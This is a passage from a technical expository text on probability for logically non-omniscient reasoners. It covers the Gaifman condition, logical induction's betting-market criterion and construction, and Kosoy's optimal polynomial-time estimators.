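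Admitting every model of PA while keeping G3 does not help either. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. PA can prove each case by a finite calculation, so the first n cases together have probability 1 for every n. By G3, the conjecture then has probability 1, even if PA cannot prove it. "PA is consistent" gets probability 1 in the same way, since each of its cases is the claim that a particular number does not code a proof of 0=1. Once sentences of this kind have their true values, the same reasoning applies to sentences with one more layer of "for all" or "there is", and so on through all of arithmetic, so Tarski's theorem applies again.

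Mercier and colleagues therefore drop both the fixed domain and the Gaifman condition, and restate G1 and G2 in terms of what PA proves. For pure arithmetic, the new axioms require only coherence over PA.

Some assignments that meet the new axioms are arithmetically definable. The construction, which goes back to work by Solomon Feferman in 1960, takes the sentences in order. It accepts each one unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. A program can approach this assignment by treating each sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation. It may have to revise an answer, but only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles. However, the program cannot in general determine whether an answer has settled.

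Evidence cannot change the probabilities in an assignment of zeros and ones, so Mercier and colleagues also mix several such assignments. Suppose one is built by first accepting "raven 1 is black", another by first accepting its negation, and each has weight 1/2. The mixture then gives "raven 1 is black" probability 1/2, and seeing the raven changes the probabilities.

The order of the list can determine the answer. PA refutes neither "PA is consistent" nor "PA is inconsistent", so the construction accepts whichever comes first. Two people who use different lists can therefore become certain of opposite answers, even though both assignments are coherent. The new axioms make the probabilities definable, but they do not guarantee the agreement that G3 required.

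Mercier and colleagues are not satisfied with probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit, because nobody knows at any stage how far off the current value is. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They contrast this with the statistics of large samples, where a scientist can often say how quickly an estimate improves. No method that is coherent only in the limit can provide such a guarantee. If a program could compute how long to wait for a value within 2⁻ⁿ of the limit, we could wait that long and read off the value, and the assignment would be computable.

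### Learning a general law from its instances

The Gaifman condition has an attraction that is easy to miss when it is only causing trouble. Without it, a reasoner may see endless confirming instances of a law and never become confident of the law itself. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, keep the condition for this reason. Their example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Once the first n ravens have turned out black, its probability is

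P(all ravens are black) / P(the first n ravens are black).

The top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom shrinks. The fraction tends to 1 only if the top is above zero and the bottom approaches the top. If the top is 0.01 and the bottom levels off at 0.02, confidence in the law never rises above one half, however many black ravens appear. The Gaifman condition ensures that the bottom falls far enough. To keep the top above zero, Hutter and colleagues add a condition named after Antoine Augustin Cournot. It requires a positive probability for every sentence that has a suitable model, roughly one with enough named objects to reveal any difference between two properties. They prove that an assignment can learn every general law with such a model if and only if it meets both conditions.

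The natural-looking alternative of giving each raven an independent 1/2 chance of being black prevents a reasoner from learning from the ravens it sees. The probability that the first n are all black is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. After seeing a million black ravens, the reasoner still gives the next one a 1/2 chance of being black and is still certain that a raven of another colour exists.

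Hutter and colleagues show that assignments meeting both conditions exist. They list all the sentences that have a suitable model, choose one such model for each, and give the ith choice a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. No program can carry this out, because none can decide which sentences belong on the list, and Hutter and colleagues leave practical approximation as an open problem. Whoever builds the assignment also chooses the order of the list and the models. A law starts with a high probability if it is near the top of the list and a tiny one if it is far down, so two builders can disagree for a long time about how many black ravens are enough to make it likely that all ravens are black.

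Garrabrant and colleagues reject the proposal because it has no computable approximation, citing a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski. For arithmetic, Tarski's theorem already gives a reason. If a program's estimates converge to an assignment, a formula of arithmetic can define that assignment by describing the program and its limit. But no formula can define an assignment that meets the Gaifman condition.

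Sawin and Demski showed that there is also a serious drawback to a much more modest aim, which is to approach certainty about true sentences of a simple kind. These sentences, called Π₁, say that every number passes a test that a program can carry out, as Goldbach's conjecture does. A Π₂ sentence says that for every number there is another that passes such a test with it. The twin prime conjecture is an example, since it says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the result in *New report* (2014). If a computable method converges to probability 1 on true Π₁ sentences and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences.

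A liar-type sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose a program prints a new estimate for every sentence each day, and the estimates converge to coherent probabilities, with probability 1 for every true Π₁ sentence. Let K be the sentence "for every day there is a later day on which the estimate for this sentence is below 0.001".

Suppose that K is false. Then for some day N, the sentence "The estimate for K never falls below 0.001 after day N" is true. This sentence is Π₁, so it has probability 1. It implies that K is false, so K has probability 0. But then the estimates for K converge to 0 and must fall below 0.001 after day N, which contradicts the supposition.

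So K is true, and its estimate falls below 0.001 infinitely often. Since the estimates converge, their limit is at most 0.001. In the limit, the program assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to K being false, even though K is true. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller number makes the error worse.

This argument yields only a peculiar sentence about the program's own estimates, so it gives no reason to think that the program would misjudge the twin prime conjecture. But it does limit how far we can extend Gödel's remark about the digits of pi, that the probability of a general claim tends to 1 as one verifies more and more cases. The claim he discussed is a Π₁ sentence. If a program's probabilities are coherent in the limit and tend to 1 for every true Π₁ sentence, the program must also give some false sentences probabilities near 1.

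### What a reasoner can give up

One way out is to restrict the language, as Gaifman and Snir did when they asked for definitions of only the simplest empirical probabilities. Mercier and colleagues consider a milder restriction that allows arithmetical sentences with up to a fixed number of layers of "for all" and "there is". Definable assignments exist for this language, but computable ones exist only if every "for all" and "there is" has an upper bound, as in "some number below 1,000". The bounded language still includes the question about the digit of pi, but a computable assignment for it just calculates the digit. It excludes "PA is consistent".

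Hutter and colleagues give up computability instead. Their assignment describes what an ideal reasoner would believe, and one can judge real methods by how close they come to it. But a limited reasoner cannot follow it as advice, just as it cannot follow advice to be logically omniscient.

The remaining possibility is to stop requiring coherence at every moment. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. This is close to Hacking's rule, and like that rule, it constrains a reasoner's beliefs little before the reasoner has the proofs.

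Demski proposed a method that becomes coherent in the limit. As Jeremy Hahn describes it, one draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and skips any that contradict the earlier draws or already follow from them. The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process makes it true. Over PA, both "PA is consistent" and its negation have some chance of coming up first, so neither ever reaches probability 1. Their exact probabilities depend on their lengths, and therefore on the notation. No program can always detect a contradiction, but a program can search for longer each day and converge on these probabilities.

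Convergence alone, like eventual agreement, puts no constraint on the probabilities before the proofs are found. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds a condition on the probabilities before they reach their limit. Suppose an efficient program lists claims in groups of three, and PA proves of each group that exactly one claim in it is true. Then the probabilities assigned on day n to the claims in the nth group must add up to nearly 1 once n is large, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then. A modified version of Demski's method meets this condition.

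The condition also applies to larger groups, such as the ten possible values of a remote digit of pi. For digits far enough along a list, it makes the ten probabilities add up to nearly 1, but it does not require each to be a tenth. Logical induction, which also reaches coherence only in the limit, uses a stronger test that does constrain the individual probabilities.

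## Logical induction: beliefs that no efficient bettor can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. If she gives a sentence probability 0.3 today, anyone may buy shares in it from her or sell them to her at 30 cents each. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Roughly, her probabilities meet the logical induction criterion if no betting strategy that a computer can work out quickly will make unlimited gains from her while risking a limited amount.

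### Prices, worlds and traders

The reasoner publishes a list of prices each day, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each list gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, and a program must be able to compute the whole sequence. Only the price published that day counts as her belief, which keeps what she already believes separate from what she could work out with more time. For example, most people know at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but have to count when the row of ones is long.

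The deductive process is a sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world may still be impossible. Until the deductive process reveals a remote digit of pi, some plausible worlds make it a 7 and others make it a 4. Some even make it both, if nothing in Dₙ yet rules that out.

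A trader is a program that places orders. On day n it produces a formula for how many shares to buy or sell in each of a finite number of sentences, given the prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficient if it writes the formula in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. The formula may use prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division by a quantity that is first raised to 1 if it is below 1. These all vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can cause only a small change in the order. For example, a trader can't sell nothing at 0.6 and a full share at every price above it, but it can sell an amount that rises steadily from nothing at 0.6 to a full share at 0.61. Without the continuity requirement, there might be no price at which a trader would stop trading, as the liar-type sentence shows.

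To define exploitation, take a day n and a world that is plausible on that day. Add up the trader's cash and its shares, valuing each share at $1 or nothing according to that world, and subtract what it would owe on the shares it has sold. Do this for every day and every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the prices if the resulting numbers have a lower bound but no upper bound. The criterion is then:

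*A computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it relative to that process.*

Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has spent $10 by then, which is the most it could ever lose. From then on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

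A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Garrabrant and colleagues take two independent sentences, A and B, for which the theory proves "A or B". A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in total. The trader has gained at least $5 without anyone finding out which sentence is true. The definition allows bets on independent sentences, which MacFie excluded, because it values a trader's whole portfolio in every plausible world.

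Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using such prices when two programs that can read each other's code have to decide whether to cooperate before either has proved what the other will do. The price of "the other program cooperates" would give each program a probability to act on.

### Why the traders have to be slower than the reasoner

For every computable reasoner, there is a computable trader that can exploit it. For example, the algorithm described below gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences a day. A trader with enough time could compute that day's list before trading, find a trivial theorem that is missing from it, such as "k = k" for some very large k, and get a share for free. Once the theorem is proved, the share is worth $1. By repeating this every day, the trader can make unlimited gains at no risk.

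Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves two related results about ordinary asset prices. For every computable trader whose orders are exact fractions, there is a computable sequence of prices on which it never makes a gain. The construction runs the trader's program and moves the price against it. If the trader holds one share in the first period and bets on a fall of one share in the second, a price that goes from 100 to 90 and back up to 99 makes it lose 10 and then 9. Conversely, for every computable sequence of prices that moves in each period, some computable trader profits every time, because it can run the price program and see the next move. The advantage therefore lies with whichever side can compute the other's next step. In logical induction, the reasoner has this advantage because she may compute for longer than any of the traders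 she has to withstand.

She has less freedom than Svozil's price program, though. A share in a theorem will be worth $1 once the theorem is proved, so marking theorems down won't ruin a trader who buys them, and she can stop the trader from profiting only by pricing them correctly.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the criterion as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that prices already reflect the information traders could use to beat the market.

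### Comparison with the classic Dutch book argument

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the criterion as a weaker version of the condition that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner. Hacking and, later, the philosopher Ellery Eells had called for such a weakening. The two arguments compare as follows.

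| | Classic argument | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What a probability commits her to | Buying or selling bets at that price | The same, at each day's price |
| Who may bet against her | Anyone, whatever they know | Efficient traders whose orders vary continuously with the prices |
| Which outcomes count | All logically possible worlds | All worlds that the deductive process has not yet ruled out |
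| What counts as failure | One set of bets that loses money in every possible world | Dealings with one trader whose possible losses are limited and whose possible gains are not |
| What she must do to avoid it | Be coherent at all times | Stop making any kind of mistake that an efficient trader can keep profiting from |

The second and third rows answer Hacking's complaint. Losing ninety cents on a ticket for a remote digit does not count as a failure here, because no efficient trader could have known the digit. Even if one could have, a single loss is finite. She fails only if some efficient method would keep finding such tickets forever.

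In the fourth row, the criterion is stricter than the classic argument. A Dutch book must make money whatever happens, but a trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's worth grows without limit in just some of the worlds that remain plausible, as long as it never falls below a fixed level in any of them. Coherence permits certainty either way about "PA is consistent", but the criterion rules out both in the limit, because a trader could build up unlimited wealth in worlds that the reasoner has dismissed without proof.

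### Two mistakes and the traders that punish them

Suppose a program takes a number as input, always prints 0, 1 or 2, and takes very long to run. For one input, the reasoner prices the three outputs at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A trader sells the reasoner one share of each for $1.20 in total. Exactly one output is correct, so the trader pays the reasoner $1.00 for that share and keeps 20 cents. The trader doesn't need to know which output is correct or what the program does.

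The trader has to control its risk. Until the deductive process rules it out, there is a plausible world in which all three sentences are true, and in that world the trader owes $3.00 and is down $1.80. If it sold a new set of shares every day, these possible losses could add up without limit, and it wouldn't count as exploiting anyone. So it waits until one set of shares is settled before selling the next. Each day it can check by running the deductive process for a limited number of steps, treating the shares as open until it sees the answer. If the three prices add up to 1.20 for infinitely many inputs, the trader collects 20 cents infinitely often.

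In a logical inductor, the day-n prices of the three outputs for the nth input must therefore add up to nearly 1 once n is large. *Inductive Coherence* required this for groups of three. The logical induction criterion implies it for groups of any fixed size, and Garrabrant and colleagues extend it to every linear relation between truth values that a program can list efficiently. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

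The reasoner can make the second mistake even if her prices are consistent. Take the list "digit number 10ⁿ of pi is a 7", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose she prices every sentence on it at 0.2 until it is settled. She may price the other nine digits so that all ten prices add up to 1. But if one sentence in ten on the list is true, a trader who sells shares to her at 20 cents each pays out 10 cents a share on average. After a thousand settled shares, the trader has taken in $200 and paid out about $100. If she had priced them at 0.05, the trader would have bought shares instead. These trades give her a reason to price each digit at one in ten, whereas coherence allows any ten prices that add up to 1.

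### Building a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, some program meets the criterion, and they construct one. Each step of the construction includes at least one choice that the builder could have made differently.

The algorithm lists traders by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs a trader's program for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid trade in that time, the algorithm accepts it, and otherwise the trader does nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, and trader k starts trading on day k. The order of the list depends on the programming language and on how the pairs are numbered, and no choice of either is more correct than another. The polynomial time limit is also a choice, and restricting traders to n² steps would give a faster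 but less capable reasoner.

**Capping their losses.** Some traders on the list would run up unlimited debts, and no general method can identify them in advance. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Suppose that in some plausible world a copy with a budget of $5 has already lost $4, and its next order could lose another $3. The algorithm cuts the order to a third of its size, and the copy stops trading from the next day. If the original trader's losses would never reach a copy's budget, that copy trades exactly as the original would. So if a trader exploits the prices, one of its copies does too.

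A single firm combines the budgeted copies of all the traders. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and the firm's order is the weighted sum of all the copies' orders. The weights shrink so fast that the firm can lose at most $2 in any plausible world, even though it contains infinitely many traders in the long run. If any copy makes unlimited gains, the firm does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of those gains and can lose at most $2 on everything else.

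These particular weights are only a convenience. *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy 2017) shows, in a more general setting that ignores computing limits, that the construction works with any positive weights for which the sum of weight times budget is finite. A builder could, for example, give the millionth trader more weight than all the others combined.

**Finding the prices.** The firm's order depends on today's prices, and the algorithm must set those prices so that the firm can't profit. To see that such prices exist, suppose we adjust a list of prices by adding to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. If the result is below 0 we set it to 0, and if it is above 1 we set it to 1. This adjustment varies continuously with the prices because the traders' orders do, so by Brouwer's fixed-point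 theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade in a given sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, so it can't profit in any world.

Suppose there is only one sentence to price, and the firm buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. The adjustment changes the price from p to p + (0.6 − p), which is 0.6 for any starting price. So the price is 0.6, and the firm doesn't trade.

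But there may be several fixed points. If the firm buys p − 0.5 shares, buying more as the price rises, then 0, 0.5 and 1 are all fixed points. At price 1 it buys half a share for 50 cents, which is the most the half share can be worth. On day n, the algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices in some order and accepts the first list at which the firm cannot gain more than 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. A different search order could lead to a different price.

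Over all days, the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If any efficient trader made unlimited gains, the firm would too, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

The steps also limit how much a single trader can extract. The copy with number k and budget b can never be more than 3·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars ahead, because the firm would otherwise have gained more than $1. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, that is $98,304. For a trader a thousand places down the list, the limit has more than 300 digits. The limit is finite, so the criterion holds, but how soon the prices must reflect a pattern depends heavily on where the builder's list happens to put the trader that detects it.

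So the algorithm has little claim to be canonical. The criterion is the best candidate here, because its definition doesn't use the list, the weights or the search, although it does use polynomial time.

### What every logical inductor guarantees

The following results hold for every computable logical inductor over a consistent theory, however one builds it.

The price of each sentence converges to a limit, written P∞(s). If a price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high, and make at least 20 cents a share each time.

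The prices are *coherent in the limit*. The proof is close to the classic Dutch book argument, except that the trader waits until the relevant theorem has appeared and the prices have nearly stopped moving. Demski's method also achieves coherence in the limit.

*Timely belief.* Suppose an efficient program lists theorems s₁, s₂, s₃, .... Then Pₙ(sₙ) tends to 1. The program has to write the sentences down quickly, but it doesn't have to prove them, and their proofs can be any length. PA may be unable to prove that the slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but it can prove each instance by running the program on that input. For large n, a logical inductor becomes confident of the nth instance by day n, even if the run won't finish until day 2ⁿ or far later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After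 checking enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

The choice to compare sentence n with day n makes little difference. If a list is efficient, so are the list of every second sentence on it and the list of sentences in positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so the price of the nth sentence on each of these lists must also be right by day n. A related theorem shows that once the prices on such a list fit the pattern, they do not drift away from it.

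*Learned frequencies.* A list of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences tends to p in every infinite selection that an efficient method can make from it, where the method may use the reasoner's own prices. If an efficient program lists such sentences, Pₙ(sₙ) tends to p. This result gives a probability of one in ten that a remote digit of pi is a seven, assuming that no efficient method can pick out places where sevens are unusually common or rare. Nobody has proved that assumption. If such a method existed, a logical inductor would learn to use it.

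In some lists of sentences, the fraction that are true never settles down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list that comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if a certain very remote digit of pi, different for each block, is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute these digits should assign each sentence a probability of 0.5. But after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences so far are true, and the next block may make most of them false. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by measuring the frequency only on selections of sentences spaced far enough apart that earlier answers are known before later predictions are made. It gives 0.5, as desired.

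*Non-dogmatism.* A sentence's limiting price is above 0 unless the theory refutes it, and below 1 unless the theory proves it. The proof uses a trader with $1 who buys one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another when it falls to 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would accumulate unlimited shares without ever spending more than $1. Since the theory never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth $1.

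This settles part of the second test question. Over PA, the limiting price of "PA is consistent" lies strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. The reasoner becomes almost certain that there is no contradiction within any computable bound on proof length, while still having some doubt that PA is consistent. This violates the Gaifman condition, which no computable method that converges to coherent probabilities can satisfy.

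*Occam bounds.* For a sentence s that the theory doesn't refute,

P∞(s) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(s)).

Here κ(s) is the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program) print s, and C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the sentence. The bound therefore guarantees more belief to simple sentences than to complicated ones. The guarantee is small, though. If the shortest input for "PA is consistent" has 500 bits, the bound keeps that sentence's price above C/2⁵⁰⁰. Switching to another universal computer changes C but not the form of the bound. A matching upper bound holds for sentences that the theory doesn't prove.

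*Dominance of the universal semimeasure.* In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method for predicting a sequence of zeros and ones. The universal semimeasure M gives each finite string the probability that a universal computer's output begins with that string when the computer is fed coin tosses in place of a program. A thousand zeros in a row get a far higher probability than 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, because a short program prints them and a short program is easy to hit by chance. M is called a semimeasure because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of a string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. M predicts as well as any computable predictor, up to a bounded amount of error, but no program can compute it.

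To compare the two, add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language that the axioms don't constrain, and let them stand for the bits of an unknown sequence. Then for some positive constant C and every finite string x, P∞(x) ≥ C·M(x), so a logical inductor's limiting prices also serve as an ideal predictor of observed data. M does not dominate P∞ in return. The limiting prices give positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of PA. M can't do this, because one could then produce such an extension at random with a positive chance of success, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof that this is impossible.

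One can also start with a logical inductor that has no axioms and condition it on the axioms of PA, by dividing the price of "A and the axioms" by the price of the axioms. The result is a logical inductor over PA, even though early prices can produce impossible conditional probabilities. For example, if "A and B" is priced at 0.12 on day 17 and B at 0.01, the conditional probability is 1,200%, which must be capped at 100%.

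Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen features that they or earlier writers wanted in such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation in practice, and ten others followed. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The result does show that the criterion is more than an arbitrary rule with a single purpose, but it doesn't meet the coincidence test, which requires separate standards, based on different ideas, to accept exactly the same procedures. Each of the ten features follows from the criterion, but nobody has shown that a reasoner with all ten must be a logical inductor.

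### Slow running and unknown waiting times

The algorithm is too slow to be practical. To set the prices on day n, it runs n traders, checks many combinations of truth values for each budget, and tries lists of fractions as prices until one works. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends on how the traders and fractions are ordered. They present the algorithm as a theoretical account that is "ultimately impractical".

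A faster program might meet the same criterion, but long waiting times are a problem for *every* logical inductor over a theory like PA. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the deadline when the price is still outside the margin. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If not, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second succeeds once the margin is small enough. But no program can decide which sentences PA proves, so the deadlines can't be computed.

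In the pi example, suppose that the deductive process reveals digit number 10ⁿ on about day 10ⁿ, and that a cautious trader sells the nth sentence on day n and waits for it to settle before selling another. A sale on day 10 settles on day 10¹⁰, about 27 million years later. The next sale then concerns a digit whose position is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A cleverer trader would do better by selling shares in digits that are about to be revealed. But the criterion sets no deadline for her prices to improve, and she could publish any prices for the first billion days without violating it.

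Garrabrant and colleagues reply by comparing logical induction with Solomonoff's predictor. Nobody can run that predictor either, but its basic method of consulting many simple experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in practical statistics. A small collection of fast traders and an approximate search for stable prices might work well in some limited field. In 2016 they called this an empirical question that "remains to be tested".

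The comparison is a fair defence of logical induction as theory, but it is less help to someone who needs to know soon what to believe about the 10^100th digit. The guarantee of one in ten applies only to sentences far enough along a list, and nobody can compute how far that is. A mathematician also can't direct the algorithm's effort to a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, so Savage's request for an account of the time and effort that thinking takes remains unanswered.

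### The limit fails the test

A reasoner who published a logical inductor's limiting prices P∞ every day from the start could be exploited, even though those prices are coherent and the inductor's earlier prices may not be. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that the same is true of any prices that never change.

The argument uses a branching family of sentences that the theory leaves open, such as those describing the first m bits of an unknown sequence. For each m there are 2ᵐ of them, exactly one of which is true. Coherent prices for them add up to 1, so at least one costs no more than 1/2ᵐ. (Incoherent constant prices are easier to exploit.) A trader goes through all the sentences, each day selling what it bought the day before and spending a dollar on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it gets its dollar back each time and never risks more than that.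 Eventually it reaches a sentence that costs at most 1/1,024 and buys at least 1,024 shares, and later one that costs less than a millionth and buys over a million. While it holds those shares, it is worth that many dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true. Its possible worth therefore has no upper bound, so it exploits the prices.

A changing market avoids this exploitation because its prices can respond to the trader's orders. The criterion is therefore partly a rule about how prices move. It is odd that a standard of good belief rules out the beliefs that a perfect reasoner of this kind would end up with. The trader's gains are also peculiar, because in any one world it is down a dollar on most days and rich on a few, and it always sells before anyone pays out.

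An unpublished proposal weakens the criterion so that a trader exploits the prices only if it actually makes the money. Some constant prices pass this weaker test. According to its proponents, a computable sequence of prices passes the weaker test if and only if it passes the original one. If so, the objection matters little here, because any limited reasoner is computable and P∞ is not. The two tests would disagree only about uncomputable reasoners, and the range of acceptable procedures for a limited reasoner would be unchanged.

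### Whether resisting exploitation is a virtue

Most people who wonder about a digit of pi never bet on it, and a reasoner who declines every bet can hold any probabilities without losing money. This raises the question of why losing money to an imaginary trader should count against a *belief* rather than a betting policy.

The usual answer, for the classic argument too, is that the bets only reveal an existing fault. This is convincing for the three outputs. Prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, which is wrong whether or not anyone trades on them, because exactly one of the outputs is correct. The answer also works for the digits, where a price of 0.2 is a poor estimate for a list in which one sentence in ten is true, and the trader's profit measures how poor it is.

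For independent sentences the answer is weaker. The trader that enforces non-dogmatism piles up shares that will never pay out, and it is wealthy only in worlds that the axioms fail to rule out. If PA is consistent, a reasoner who became certain of its consistency would be right but would still fail the criterion. The criterion treats her certainty as a fault because it assumes that certainty requires a proof. Someone who cares only about truth in the whole numbers has no reason to agree.

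A reasoner can also fail the logical induction criterion because of errors that barely affect her average accuracy. Imagine she prices the nth theorem on some efficient list at 1 every day, except on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when she prices it at 0.5. By day one million she has made six mistakes, and her average error is three millionths. A trader can buy on those days, as often as its limit on risk allows, and gain 50 cents each time forever, so she is not a logical inductor. Excluding her makes some sense, because her mistakes follow a pattern that a simple program could correct. But if the aim is to be close to the truth on most questions, she is doing extremely well.

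## Other standards: average error, heuristic argument and local coherence

One can judge a reasoner by her average error instead of by whether traders can profit from her probabilities. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016) turns this idea into an exact standard. Other writers judge a probability by the arguments behind it, or only by whether it fits with the reasoner's other probabilities.

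### Average error over many questions

Kosoy starts with a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of ten to one that the number is not prime. The person taking the bet can't factor it in her head, but she knows that about 1 in ln N of the numbers near N are prime, which is 6.3% here. She can see at a glance that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number, and ruling them out multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which raises it to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds the starting figure to 6% and gets 22%.) The bet is worth taking at ten to one, although she would lose it because the number is 271 × 28,099.

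On this number alone, an estimate of 0 would have beaten 24%, which bears out MacFie's point that one can only rate a method over a set of questions. Kosoy goes further and adds a distribution over instances, which is a rule for drawing an input at random at each size k. For example, the rule might make all k-digit numbers equally likely. Let t(x) be 1 if the answer for input x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P has the mean squared error

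E[(P(x) − t(x))²],

where E is the average over inputs of size k. P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if it runs in a number of steps polynomial in k and, for every rival Q that does the same,

error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on.

Squaring the error matters because the plain distance from the truth can reward a reasoner for claiming certainty she doesn't have. Suppose one sentence in ten is true and no efficient method can tell which. Giving every sentence 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.09, while giving them all 0.2 or 0 has an error of 0.10. If we used the plain distance instead, the best constant answer would be 0.

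By this standard, 24% is the wrong answer for the number plate. Mathematicians have known an efficient test for primality since 2002, so an optimal estimator for primes runs the test and outputs 0 or 1. The figure of 24% suits someone with a few seconds and no paper, but this standard treats every polynomial running time as feasible, so it doesn't account for limits as tight as hers.

Intermediate probabilities remain when the question is truly hard. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. In one kind of problem, the reasoner sees such a function's output for a random input and must estimate the probability that the input has some yes-or-no feature that is hard to guess from the output. Kosoy proves that if one-way functions exist, there are problems of this kind for which answering 0.5 every time is optimal. Someone with unlimited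 time could recover the input, but no efficient method does noticeably better than always answering 0.5.

Optimal estimators also behave much as probabilities should, and Kosoy derives this from their accuracy instead of assuming it. Under some conditions they are calibrated, so 60% to 70% of the inputs they rate between 0.6 and 0.7 have the answer yes, apart from a small error. If two sets don't overlap, adding suitable optimal estimators for each gives an optimal estimator for the two sets together. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate of A among the cases where B holds, as long as B is not too rare. Multiplying the estimates for A and B gives an optimal estimate for "A and B" in one kind of situation where knowing B doesn't help an efficient program with A.

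Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator exists for every problem if we loosen "noticeably" somewhat and give the estimator a short string of advice for each input size. In the proof, the advice is simply the best short program for inputs of that size, and the theorem provides no way of finding it. A second, more useful theorem covers problems for which a program can efficiently produce random instances together with answers that are right on average. The estimator then generates a large batch of these instances and answers, runs every short program on the instances, and uses the program with the lowest error.

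The main weakness is that the question doesn't determine the distribution. 24% is a sensible quick estimate if the number plate came from a list of all seven-digit numbers, but the answer is 0 if it came from a machine that multiplies pairs of primes. The number is the same in both cases, and mathematics doesn't determine which source to assume.

Even with a fixed distribution over questions, optimality does not determine the answer to a single question. Suppose an estimator is optimal for "digit number x of pi is a 7", with x drawn uniformly from the first 10ᵏ positions, and we change its answer at position 10^100 to 0.99. For large k, this alters the average error by at most 1/10ᵏ, which is negligible, so the altered estimator is also optimal. Kosoy proves that two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average, but they can still differ widely on a single question.

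### Presuming independence

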